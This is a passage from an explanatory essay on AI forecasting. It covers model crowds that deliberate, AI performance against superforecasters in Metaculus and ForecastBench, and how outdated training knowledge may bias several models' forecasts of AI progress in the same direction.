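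Letting models discuss a question is another way to use their differences. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested this by having groups of identical or different models exchange forecasts and reasons, with either the same or separate information. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), discussion made the mixed groups more accurate but not the groups of identical models. The survey also reports that models are less likely to converge when each has separate evidence. Giving them separate evidence may therefore be an easier way to get variety than adding another company's model.

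### AI forecasters in tournaments

Language models have become much more accurate since the ones Spiro tested. Metaculus compared a team of the best AI systems with a team of its top human forecasters in four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The human team scored higher every time, by the widest margin in the last tournament. But on September 5th, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and AI, for the first time. Other AI systems finished second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such contests to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head tests.

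ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, uses an ensemble of models, and another model combines their reasoning into a final forecast. The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to relying on the 2024 baseline. Good Judgment represents superforecasters and so has an interest in the result, but the Institute acknowledges the same weakness.

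Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters receive the current market price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11th clearly beat that price, after allowing for the number of tests. Systems that stay close to the price will be accurate and will agree with each other, but their agreement adds no information beyond the price itself.

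High scores in these contests are good evidence that AI forecasts are useful on ordinary questions about the near future, but weak evidence that the models in a crowd make independent errors. A crowd of accurate models can win even if all of them get the few surprising questions wrong.

### Forecasting AI with outdated knowledge

Language models may fail together when they forecast progress in AI. A model's knowledge comes mostly from text written before its training cutoff. Unless it searches for newer results, it may treat the best AI system described in that text as the best one today. Many models also place their own cutoff too early. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists Claude Sonnet 4 as giving April 2024 when its developer gives January 2025, and Grok 4 as giving October 2023 when its developer gives November 2024.

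Suppose three models start their forecasts from time horizons that are 9, 12 and 15 months out of date, while the true horizon doubles every 131 days. Their starting values are too low by factors of about 4, 7 and 11. The forecasts differ enough to look like a reasonable range of opinion, but all are too low, and so is any weighted average of them.

Web search should reduce this error but may not remove it. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark on which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Retrieving recent articles reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. The lean towards yes could push the other way, particularly if it is as strong on technology questions as Spiro's small sample suggests. These two effects therefore don't show in which direction the models err overall on AI.

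The evidence from actual forecasts of AI progress is mostly anecdotal. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* states that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated this progress every year, which agrees with Todd's finding for superforecasters. For example, in the summer of 2026 these forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved math problems, that year. One such miss proves little, and some experts suspect that a single surprise caused all the misses, which may also be true of the human panels' misses.

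Telling a model to assume faster progress does not seem to help. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecaster asked to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what those views imply.

We have found no direct test of whether outdated knowledge of the state of the art biases several models' forecasts of AI in the same direction. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) studies a related question, but predicting the result of one experiment is different from predicting when the whole field will cross a threshold. A direct test would ask models with different training cutoffs to forecast benchmark results not yet known, once using only their own knowledge and once with a short briefing on the current best scores. If outdated knowledge is the main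 cause of the shared bias, the models with the oldest cutoffs should be furthest off without the briefing, and the briefing should move nearly all the forecasts in the same direction. Any error the models still share after the briefing would need another explanation.
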